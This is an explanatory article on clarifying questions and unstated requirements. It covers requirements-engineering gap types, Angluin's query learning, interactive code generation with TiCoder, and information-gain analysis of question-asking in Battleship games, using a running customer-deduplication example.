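# Asking clarifying questions to recover unstated requirements

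## What a task specification leaves out

A clarifying question asks the person who set a task what they want when the instructions don't say. Builders ask clients such questions, and pharmacists ask doctors. In software, the practice belongs to requirements engineering, which *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) describes as studying and documenting what a system should do, independently of how it will do it. AI researchers took up the subject more recently, because people now give language models short requests that leave a lot out.

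People usually have a good reason for leaving things out. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that it spares everyone the tedium of making everything explicit, and that it works as long as both sides share the same understanding of what is left unsaid. When they do not, the instruction still looks complete.

Writing a longer specification helps less than one might expect. Meyer's example is a text-formatting problem by the computer scientist Peter Naur: split a text into lines, breaking only at a blank or an existing line break, filling each line as far as possible, with no line longer than a fixed maximum. The rules don't cover a word longer than the maximum. The testing experts John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart noticed the omission and wrote a replacement four times as long, which Meyer then criticised in turn. Meyer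 argues that each explanation a writer adds to fill a possible gap creates new sources of confusion and a need for still more explanation. Meyer wrote another version by translating the problem into mathematics and back. It covers the long word (print up to the maximum, then report an error), but is twice as long as Naur's. People can close a gap once they see it, but this problem took two rounds of published criticism even though it had only three rules.

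### Specification, gap and query

The *specification* is everything the asker has received about the task: instructions, examples, tests, or a reward function (a formula that scores a learning system's behaviour). The *intended behaviour* is what the person who set the task would want done in each case, whether or not they said so. A *gap* is a point on which the specification does not settle the intended behaviour. An *unspecified input* is a case that may arise in the task but for which the specification does not determine the right output or action, such as Naur's over-long word.

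A *query* is a question put to someone or something that can report the intended behaviour. An *oracle* is an idealised answerer who always knows the intended behaviour and reports it correctly. No such person exists, but the idealisation is common in research. Unusually, *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), a study of models that write programs, explicitly lists correct answers among its assumptions.

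A vague sentence does not always leave a gap in a specification, because the examples are also part of the specification and can supply the missing detail. Wu and Fard (2024) found this in *HumanEvalComm*, where they deliberately made 164 short programming problems unclear so that a model would have to ask questions. Shortening "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" might not hide the order, because the sample outputs still showed it. They had to add misleading text, such as "descendingly or ascendingly", to make the problem unclear.

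### Eight readings of one request

Suppose a manager sends an assistant, human or machine, a file with the request "remove duplicate customer records from this list". An attentive assistant sees three open points:

- whether the addresses a@x and A@x belong to the same customer;
- whether to keep the earliest or the latest record of each customer;
- whether to sort the output or leave it in its original order.

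Each of the three points has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 *candidate interpretations*, or complete readings of the task that fit everything specified so far. Three well-aimed questions, if answered correctly, reduce the eight to one.

That one may still be wrong. Some of the records are under a legal hold, an order to preserve material that a lawsuit may need, and nobody may ever delete them. The manager would insist on this if anyone raised it, but it occurs to neither the manager nor the assistant. If a customer has two records with identical addresses and both are under the hold, all eight interpretations delete one of them, so the correct program was not among the candidates.

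### Kinds of gap

Information in a specification can be missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Meyer's 1985 list of "seven sins of the specifier", which *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) reproduces, includes all three. Silence, Meyer's term for missing information, means that no part of the text covers some feature of the problem. Ambiguity means that readers can interpret a passage in at least two ways, and contradiction means that two or more passages define the same feature incompatibly. In the customer list example, the manager didn't specify whether to keep the earliest or the latest entry, and "duplicate" may or may not include entries that differ only in capitalization. The request would be contradictory if the manager wrote "keep the latest" but attached a sample result that kept the earliest.

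Wu and Fard show the three kinds on one tiny task, a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In the ambiguous version the description calls for numbers "incremented by a number". In the incomplete version the sentence breaks off after "incremented" and the examples are gone. In the inconsistent version the text still calls for 1, but the examples add 2. (The ambiguous version keeps examples that add 1, so on the definition above it hardly contains a gap at all.)

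The kinds can overlap. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) examines 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. Two of them set thresholds for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 falls under both. One reader will call this an ambiguity about where a range ends and another will call it a contradiction between two rules, but the engineer has to resolve it either way. A language model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and comparing the translations showed that 12 of the 64 were open to more than one reading. After a round of rewording, none were. Agreement among the translations establishes that the text now has a single reading, which need not be the one the engineers intended.

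The subject of a gap also matters. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps by whether they concern the goal (the final result and what counts as finished), the context (the inputs, sources and circumstances of the work) or the constraints (permitted actions, approvals, and things to preserve). *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, gives everyday examples. "Write the summary" leaves the goal open because it doesn't specify an audience or length. "Use the latest dataset" assumes context that the reader may lack. "Book a reasonable flight" leaves out a constraint, the budget. In the customer list, sorting concerns the goal. Whether capitals distinguish two addresses depends on context, because the company's other systems may or may not treat them as different. The legal hold is a constraint.

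Constraints are the easiest missing details to overlook because an assistant can finish the task without them. An assistant who doesn't know which file to clean gets stuck and asks, but one who doesn't know about the hold can produce a tidy list without seeing any reason to ask. When constraints were missing, the AI agents that Huang and colleagues tested finished the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full information, but kept to the constraints in only 4.7%.

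Wording can also hide a gap. Pu and colleagues removed information from complete task descriptions, sometimes by deleting a phrase and sometimes by replacing it with a vague one. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas an agent may notice the gap left by a deletion. But deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users. Pu and colleagues treated such cases as new tasks and excluded them from their test set, which is sensible for a benchmark. In ordinary work, they are among the worst cases because nothing in the text looks incomplete.

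### Who knows what

At a 2002 press briefing, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Gervasi and colleagues added the missing combination, the unknown known, which is something the customer knows and the analyst does not. Requirements engineers use these four categories to describe what customers and analysts do or don't communicate to each other.

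| | The asker | The person who set the task | In the customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | knows it | knows it and can put it into words | the records describe customers, and duplicates should go |
| Known unknown | knows that something is missing | may know the answer, may have forgotten it, or may never have considered the matter | whether a@x and A@x are one customer |
| Unknown known | does not know it | knows it, perhaps without realising | the columns must keep their order, which the manager takes for granted |
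| Unknown unknown | is unaware that anything is missing | is unaware of it too | the legal hold |

*Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) applies the same grid to DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships and was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 surveyors. Both sides knew that surveyors wanted the new system to resemble the old one. The developers also knew that they didn't understand the surveyors' work well; one of them had never been on a tanker. They did not know that surveyors preferred to settle problems by telephone, and had built a chat function that the surveyors ignored. The unknown unknowns arose because surveyors simplified their job without noticing when they described it, leaving out how constantly they adapt it to each ship.

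These gaps remained even though the developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran user tests every two to three months. The evidence comes from one company and close observation of seven surveyors, so it gives little indication of how common each kind is. But it does show that developers and users can talk willingly and at length and still miss things that both would call important.

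People leave out some requirements because they don't think of them as requirements. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its AI models should behave, calls these "background desiderata," implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their final goals. Its example is a programmer who expects the code to stay in the same language.

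The two lower rows of the table are hard to tell apart. Sporsem and colleagues count knowledge that users hold "without realizing it" as an unknown known, yet they also describe unknown unknowns as cases where users are unaware of the knowledge they rely on. The legal hold could go in either row. The manager could confirm it on hearing the right question, which is what matters for asking. If the legal department had never told the manager about the hold, the assistant would need to ask someone else to learn of it.

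### Alternatives to asking

The most common alternative to asking about a gap is the *silent guess*, which means filling the gap with an assumption without asking about it or reporting it. The DNV developers did this when they filled in blanks about the surveyors using their own logic. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

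People and machines keep guessing at unstated requirements because the guesses are often right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the instructions, and checked whether three language models from 2024 and early 2025 met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, such as a legal hold or a reminder about visas for travel abroad. The guesses were also unstable. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when nobody had requested it. Stronger models in the study guessed better, so the overall figure is probably higher now. Conditional requirements look harder to fix with stronger models, because they concern corner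 cases that are difficult to predict.

A *stated assumption* is a guess that the assistant reports, such as "I treated a@x and A@x as one customer and kept the latest record." The manager can read it quickly and doesn't have to reply, so it suits work that someone can undo. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline that includes both stated assumptions and questions: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." But the assistant can report only the assumptions it knows it is making, and nobody would think to write "I assumed that none of these records is under a legal hold".

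Searching existing records can do better on this point because it can reveal gaps that nobody had in mind. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built test scenarios in which an AI agent can discover the unstated requirement by looking around. For instance, the request "Delete old documents to free up space" isn't meant to include active projects or files without backups, and the agent can check the backups before it deletes anything. Similarly, an assistant might learn of a gap by finding a column headed "hold" in the customer database. Observing the person at work has the same advantage but takes much more time; Sporsem and colleagues spent over 80 hours on it.

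The remaining option is a cautious default, such as moving the duplicates to a separate file instead of deleting them. The held records would then survive even though nobody had thought of them. But the manager would have a second file to deal with, and because nobody would have learned of the hold, whoever emptied that file next year would destroy the records.

### Five links

For a question to recover an unstated requirement, five things have to happen:

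1. The asker notices the gap. With the legal hold, this is where everything stops.
2. The asker judges it worth asking about. An assistant may see the point about capitals and decide that it is too trivial to bother a busy manager with.
3. The question picks out the gap. "Shall I remove all the duplicates?" invites a yes that settles nothing about capitals.
4. The person answers correctly. The manager may say "keep the latest" from habit, forgetting that the accounts department relies on the date of the earliest record.
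5. The asker acts on the answer, and does not lose it between the conversation and the finished work.

If any step fails, the requirement is lost unless a guess or a default happens to satisfy it. Advice to ask usually assumes the first step, noticing that something is unclear. Anthropic wants its models to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", which helps only when the model has noticed the ambiguity. OpenAI partly addresses noticing by telling its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants. Human interviewers try to rely less on noticing a specific gap by asking open-ended questions, such as whether anything in the file must stay, but they still have to suspect that something might be missing.

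The arithmetic is unforgiving. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the asker notices the gap, and let each later $p$ be the probability that its link holds given that the earlier ones did. The chance of recovering the requirement by asking is then

$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5.$$

If each link holds 90% of the time, $P$ is about 0.59. $P$ can never exceed its smallest factor, so an assistant who would think of legal holds only 5% of the time will recover this requirement at most 5% of the time, even with well-worded questions and reliable answers from the manager.

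## Questions about a particular input

An assistant who has noticed the three open points in the customer list could ask about each one in words, or could make up a few records, show them to the manager, and ask what the cleaned list should look like. The second way, the manager doesn't need to know what "case-sensitive" means, and the assistant can run each candidate program on the same records to see which ones match the manager's answer.

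### Membership and equivalence queries

The theory of such questions comes largely from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Her paper *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studies a learner who has to identify an unknown rule by questioning an oracle. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one case and asks for the right result. In the original theory the result is yes or no, but for a program it can be any output. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a whole solution and asks whether it is right in every case. If it isn't, the oracle must return a *counterexample*, a case where the solution fails.

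Angluin gives the example of a learner who doesn't know which poker hands beat which. "Does this pair of twos beat that pair of jacks?" is a membership query, and the answer is no. For an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value. The oracle could reject this by giving the same twos and jacks as a counterexample. It could also give two hands without pairs, where the first wins because its queen beats a jack. The learner would then learn that high cards matter without having thought to ask.

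Membership queries alone can be very slow. Suppose a lock opens for exactly one string of 20 zeros and ones. Each failed attempt rules out only one string, so the learner may need $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ attempts. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose that the lock never opens, and the counterexample is the combination.

The lock is a simple example of a regular set, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm that identifies any regular set using both kinds of query. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. If the oracle answers proposals with only yes or no and gives no counterexamples, the number of queries can grow exponentially, as with the lock.

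Another of Angluin's algorithms combines the two kinds of query. Suppose a bank reviews any payment that meets at least one of several sets of conditions, such as "abroad and over £10,000", and that meeting an extra condition never exempts a payment. The learner first proposes that the bank reviews nothing. It receives a counterexample, a payment that the bank would review, which might meet a dozen conditions. The learner removes those conditions one at a time, asking each time whether the bank would still review the payment, until only the necessary ones remain. It adds this set to the proposed rule and asks again whether the rule is complete. For 21 sets drawn from 40 possible conditions, this takes at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries. Without counterexamples, some rules of that size would take over a million membership queries.

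### Finding an input that separates two programs

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used questions about particular inputs to construct programs automatically. The method assembles short, loop-free programs from a set of components, such as addition and operations on single bits. One use was to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. The malware can serve as the oracle because an analyst can run it on any input and see the output.

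Lecture slides by Seshia, one of the paper's authors, give a small example of the programs involved: switch off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so that 10110 becomes 10000. The method works as a loop:

1. Find a program in the search space that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits them but gives a different output on some input. That input is a *distinguishing input*.
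3. Ask the oracle for the right output on it.
4. Add the answer to the examples, discard every program that disagrees with it, and repeat.
5. Stop when no second program can be found.

If the only example is 10110 → 10000, the program "keep only the leftmost 1" fits too. The input 11010 separates the two, because the intended program returns 11000 and the other returns 10000. The oracle answers 11000 and the second program is out. (Sometimes the answer eliminates both.)

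When the loop stops, all the programs that still fit behave identically on every input. A correct oracle never eliminates the intended program, so if the space contained that program, the result is equivalent to it. If the space did not contain it, the loop may run out of candidates, which at least exposes the problem, or it may stop at a program that fits every answer and is still wrong. The intended program must also be in the space for other methods that rely on membership queries alone, within the wider family that Jha and Seshia's *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* calls oracle-guided inductive synthesis.

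### One list for eight candidates

A single input can separate more than two programs. Suppose the assistant shows the manager these four records, each with the year of its entry, and asks for the cleaned list:

b@x 2019, b@x 2022, A@x 2020, a@x 2021

| A@x and a@x | Record kept | Order | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| one customer | earliest | original | b@x 2019, A@x 2020 |
| one customer | earliest | sorted | A@x 2020, b@x 2019 |
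| one customer | latest | original | b@x 2022, a@x 2021 |
| one customer | latest | sorted | a@x 2021, b@x 2022 |
| two customers | earliest | original | b@x 2019, A@x 2020, a@x 2021 |
| two customers | earliest | sorted | A@x 2020, a@x 2021, b@x 2019 |
| two customers | latest | original | b@x 2022, A@x 2020, a@x 2021 |
| two customers | latest | sorted | A@x 2020, a@x 2021, b@x 2022 |

All eight outputs differ, so one correct answer settles all three points. The assistant would need three well-chosen yes/no questions to do the same, because each can at best halve the candidates. Asking "Should b@x 2019, b@x 2022 become just b@x 2022?" splits the candidates evenly, but if the assistant proposes one complete output from the table, a "no" rules out only one of the eight.

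The manager saves less effort than the assistant does, because the manager must still make all three decisions to write out the answer. A manager who wants lists sorted but forgets to sort this one will select the wrong program, and the assistant will have no reason to suspect a mistake.

An open answer can also be missing from the table. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) discusses a programming exercise on removing duplicates where 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 could become either 4, 3, 5 or just 3, because "remove" might apply to every copy. None of the eight candidates removes every copy. A manager who wanted that would answer with either an empty list or just A@x 2020 and a@x 2021, and the assistant would know that none of the candidates was right.

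This method won't reveal the legal hold. None of the four records is under a hold, so a program that respects holds gives the same output as one that ignores them. A list with held duplicates would tell the two apart, but the assistant looks for inputs on which its candidates give different outputs, and all eight treat held records the same way.

### Language models that propose the tests

The 2010 method finds distinguishing inputs with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, consider this "inconceivable" for a general-purpose language such as Python. As a rougher substitute, they have a language model write many programs and use that sample as the search space.

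Their system, TiCoder, first appeared in a paper by Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). The model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and scores it by how evenly it divides them:

$$s = \frac{\min(\text{passes}, \text{failures})}{\max(\text{passes}, \text{failures})}$$

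A test scores 1 if it splits the programs evenly and 0 if every program passes it. The user sees the highest-scoring test and can accept it, reject it, or mark it undefined, as for the square root of a negative number. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for "the shared elements from two lists". Rejecting a test whose expected output repeats an element eliminates the programs that keep repeats.

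On two standard sets of short Python problems, it took an average of only 1.7 and 1.5 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent, though one accepted test may leave other requirements unclear.

Fakhoury and colleagues measured the effect on the final code, using each problem's reference solution as a stand-in for the user. Five questions with yes/no answers raised the share of problems where the top-ranked program was right by an average of 26 percentage points, or about 33 points when the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs. Both averages come from their detailed results for seven models; their abstract gives 46 points. On the larger problem set, GPT-4-32k went from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes/no question, but only to 83.7% after five. For 12.7% of those problems, none of its 100 candidate programs was right, so more questions could not have taken it past 87.3%.

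They also ran a study with 15 programmers. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to say which of the suggested programs was right, if any. One assistant only showed five programs. Another first asked whether two tests should pass, and the third first asked for the right output on two inputs. Mean correctness was 0.40 with no questions, 0.84 with yes/no questions and 0.64 when participants supplied the outputs. Only the difference between 0.40 and 0.84 was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with either form of question, and took no longer. The researchers had chosen tests that would catch at least one of the faulty programs, so the result shows how much good questions help. A model's own tests may be worse. *Intent Formalization* describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics.

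Supplying an output is riskier than confirming a proposed one, as one task shows. Participants had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone agreed when the assistant proposed 0, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

Kobalczyk and colleagues compared the same two forms of question using simulated answers from an oracle. The model proposed either a complete test, which the oracle confirmed or rejected, or only an input, for which the oracle supplied the output. They either used the model's first question or generated five and selected the one with the highest expected information gain (the one expected to reduce uncertainty most). HumanEval contains simple programming problems, and APPS contains harder ones. The figures are the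 percentage of generated programs that were correct after four questions.

| Model and problem set | Before asking | Yes/no, first question | Yes/no, selected | Open, first question | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
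| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Open questions usually did better, as expected, since each answer can carry more information. But the oracle here was a reference program, which doesn't make the slips a person might, such as writing 3 instead of 0. The gains also don't come entirely from resolving unclear instructions. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model may fail at first because the problem is too hard for it, and that extra worked examples help with that too.

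### People and models probing hidden functions

How well do people and models choose inputs when nobody scores the options for them? Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, built 96 hidden functions of six types. A participant submits inputs, sees the outputs, and then has to predict results on new cases. The smaller budget allowed ten queries and one attempt at each prediction, and the larger allowed twenty queries and two attempts. (For game strategies, the budgets were one and two practice games.)

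University students in mathematics, physics and computer science did better than the best model in 11 of 12 comparisons on easy functions. Results on hard functions were more mixed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Hard functions (number people tried) | People, smaller budget | Best model, smaller budget | People, larger budget | Best model, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in code (2) | 3 | 53 | 21 | 76 |
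| Logic circuits (3) | 67 | 47 | 67 | 83 |
| Mechanical systems (5) | 100 | 27 | 100 | 13 |
| Ciphers (3) | 67 | 0 | 67 | 13 |
| Puzzles (all) | 100 | 36 | 100 | 67 |
| Opponents' game strategies (4) | 65 | 35 | 100 | 52 |

Yin and colleagues say people won everywhere except on code, but models also led in two of the four circuit comparisons. Most of these rows cover two to five functions, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part, so only the large gaps mean much. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how current ones would compare.

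Recognition may explain the code result. The hidden algorithms were famous ones, such as heapsort, and Yin and colleagues observed that models recognised them from a few outputs, so the right program was already among the models' candidates. The mechanical systems were free combinations of moving objects and the ciphers were variations on known ones, so recognition helped less there.

On the other tasks, Yin and colleagues blame poor choice of questions. Three models did about equally well on circuits and ciphers whether they saw each answer immediately or all the answers at the end, which suggests they weren't using earlier answers to choose later questions. They also tested too little with each question. A single message containing every letter of the alphabet reveals a whole substitution cipher, much as the four-record list settles three points at once. On one cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead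 sent single letters and short words, and got every prediction wrong.

The circuit evidence is less convincing. The researchers criticize o4-mini for working through an eight-wire circuit mostly by switching on one wire at a time. But they recommend starting in nearly the same way in their appendix, so the model may have asked reasonable questions and misread the answers.

### Failures the asker had not thought of

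The asker chooses the case in a membership query, but the answerer chooses it in an equivalence query, so the reply can contain something the asker never imagined. (Angluin also describes queries about whether a proposal covers too much or too little, which return counterexamples in the same way.) If the assistant submitted its finished program to an oracle, the oracle could return a list with two identical records under a legal hold. The assistant would then learn of the problem even if it had never heard of legal holds. A membership query could reveal the problem only if the assistant happened to include such records.

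Real answerers are much worse at equivalence queries. To answer yes correctly, a reviewer has to know that the program is right on every possible input. As Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *CodeARC*, no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They gave models 1,114 hidden functions to reconstruct and approximated the equivalence query with two testing tools, which search for an input on which the model's program and the hidden function give different outputs. The best of 18 models, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, where success means only that the tools found no such input. The tools also need to run the hidden function, which is impossible when the target is what a manager intends.

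People struggle with equivalence queries even on very short programs. In the TiCoder study, participants whose assistant asked no questions were in effect answering such queries about five small functions, and their mean correctness was 0.40. Two of those who failed the first task had written their own tests, but none exposed the bug.

Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and offered random checking as a substitute. The learner draws cases at random from those that arise in practice, asks the expert for the right result on each, and compares it with the program's. If the program is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the chance that $q$ random checks all miss the error is $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. A 95% chance of catching an error therefore takes 299 checks if the error affects 1% of cases, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%.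 The calculation assumes that the expert is always right, but a manager who has never heard of the hold would approve the deletion of held records however often they came up.

A reviewer can check more cases at once by considering a general statement, such as "when two records have the same address, the program deletes the older one, whatever else the record contains". That statement applies to any list, and a manager who knows about the hold could object to "whatever else".

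## Choosing the most informative question

A question that is sure to rule out four of the eight readings of the customer list is better than one that will probably rule out only one. The asker can compare questions by their *expected information gain*, which is the asker's uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it.

The unit of uncertainty is the bit. If there are $N$ equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits, so eight candidates amount to 3 bits. If some candidates are likelier than others, the uncertainty is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is then

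$$\text{EIG}(q) = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_a p(a)\, H_{\text{after } a},$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

### Why an even split is best

The question about capitals leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, whatever the answer, so it gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit. When the assistant proposes a single output, there is a 1/8 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of a no, which leaves $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, so this question gains only 0.54 bits because a yes is so unlikely.

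For a yes/no question with a reliable answerer, the gain depends only on $p$, the probability of a yes:

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The expected information from a yes/no question is highest, at 1 bit, when $p = 1/2$, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes easier to predict. Open questions can provide more. For example, the list of four records provides all 3 bits.

The probabilities used to calculate information gain are the assistant's own estimates. If the assistant is 90% sure that the manager wants to keep the latest record, asking about it gains 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if it considered both answers equally likely. An overconfident assistant will therefore underestimate how much it would learn by asking.

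### When the answerer makes mistakes

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use a version of the formula for someone who gives the wrong yes/no answer with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{EIG}_\varepsilon = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the asker will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by the answerer's mistakes. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the asker starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Hearing yes raises the probability that yes is correct to 90%. This cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits, which is the most any yes/no question to this person can gain.

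| Probability that the true answer is yes | Gain in bits, reliable answerer | Gain in bits, one answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.412 |
| 1/8 | 0.544 | 0.253 |
| 1/100 | 0.081 | 0.025 |

So an error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information. To gather 3 bits about the customer list, the assistant would need at least six questions instead of three, and some doubt would remain.

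The formula treats mistakes as random, but some are misunderstandings. In one game that Grand and colleagues recorded, a player asked whether a ship lay "on or before c6 or d6". The partner said yes, thinking of square A2, and would have given the same answer if asked again. The player fired at one empty square after another and then complained, "you lied".

### What people ask

*Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) analysed 605 questions that 40 people had asked about 18 boards in a version of the game Battleship. Each board was a 6 × 6 grid with some squares already uncovered. It contained three ships (blue, red and purple), each two to four squares long and either horizontal or vertical. The player could ask one question about the board in plain English, provided that a single word could answer it.

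The researchers wrote each question as a small program. "How long is the blue ship?" becomes `(size Blue)`, and "Is the red ship longer than the blue ship?" becomes `(> (size Red) (size Blue))`. A computer can run such a program on every board that fits the uncovered squares, work out how likely each answer is, and calculate the question's expected information gain.

People rarely asked a useless question, but most of their questions were far less informative than the best one. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, scored the same set and found that 97% of the questions could give the player new information. The average question gained 1.27 bits, while the best human question for each board gained 3.61 on average. An average question left roughly two fifths of the possible boards, and the best left roughly a twelfth. On one board, a player asked whether there was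 a purple tile at 1A, which gained 0.39 bits, and another asked for the location of the top left part of the red ship, which gained 4.67.

The best human question was not always the most informative one possible. On one board, the best question anyone asked was "How many tiles are occupied by ships?", which gained 2.48 bits. A random search through possible programs found one that gained 3.28 bits, but it was a complicated combination of set operations with no natural wording in English.

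Rothe and colleagues found no correlation between how often people asked a question and its information gain. They also built a model that predicts people's questions from information gain, complexity and type of answer. Removing information gain made the predictions only slightly worse (the log-likelihood fell from −1,400 to −1,465), while removing complexity made them far worse (−22,993). The second drop exaggerates how much people care about brevity, because a model with no preference for short questions spreads its predictions over extremely long ones that nobody would ask.

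Players have good reason to keep questions simple. A player who cared only about information could ask for the red ship's length plus ten times the blue ship's plus a hundred times the purple ship's, which packs three answers into one number but shifts the work to the person answering. Simplicity doesn't explain the whole shortfall in information, though. On one board, "What is the location of one red tile?" gained 4.58 bits in eight words, while another player asked for the length of the purple ship and gained 1.58.

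One possible explanation is that people think of a few questions and ask the best one. Grand and colleagues simulated this in a 2024 study by having a language model propose questions and a program select the most informative. A single question from CodeLlama, a small open model, gained 0.65 bits on average. The best of five roughly matched the human average and the best of ten beat it, though even the best of 50 fell short of the best human questions. These results fit the explanation but don't show that people choose questions this way. The study also cites earlier findings that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time, look one step ahead instead of planning a series of questions, and prefer answers that are easy to interpret.

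### Questions and shots in a full game

The 2025 study turned the task into a two-player game. The captain sees a blank 8 × 8 grid that hides four ships, and on each turn either asks a question or shoots at a square. The spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots. Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs, alternating roles. Each hit earned a bonus of 20 cents and each miss cost 10 cents. The human spotters answered correctly 92.5% of the time.

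The researchers then had three language models play captain for 54 games each, with GPT-5 as the spotter. The score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and 1 is perfect. A question is redundant if it cannot gain any information. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was wrong, so the most a question could gain was 0.531 bits.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Redundant questions | Score |
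|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, questions selected by program | 14.3 | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o, shots selected by program | 12.0 | 0.348 | 6.2% | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o, both | 11.6 | 0.501 | 0.3% | 0.753 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, questions selected by program | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
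| Llama-4-Scout, shots selected by program | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, both | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.1% | 0.741 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

People and GPT-5 asked roughly eight questions a game, and their questions were rarely redundant. The two weaker models used nearly all the questions they were allowed, often at the start of the game, and about one in six was redundant. These results are from 2025, and all three models are now old.

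The program that selects questions works by sampling:

1. It draws a large sample of boards that fit everything uncovered so far.
2. The language model proposes up to ten questions, and each is translated into a short Python program.
3. Running a question's program on the sampled boards gives the probability of a yes, and the formula above turns this into an expected gain.
4. The captain asks the question with the highest gain.
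5. After the answer, each board that agrees with it keeps 0.9 of its weight and each board that disagrees keeps 0.1. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

This nearly doubled the information in Llama-4-Scout's questions and almost eliminated the redundant ones, yet its score rose by only 0.026 and GPT-4o's by 0.021, probably because these models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When a program instead chose the shots, picking the square that most often held a ship in the weighted boards, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.685, even though it still asked its own poor questions.

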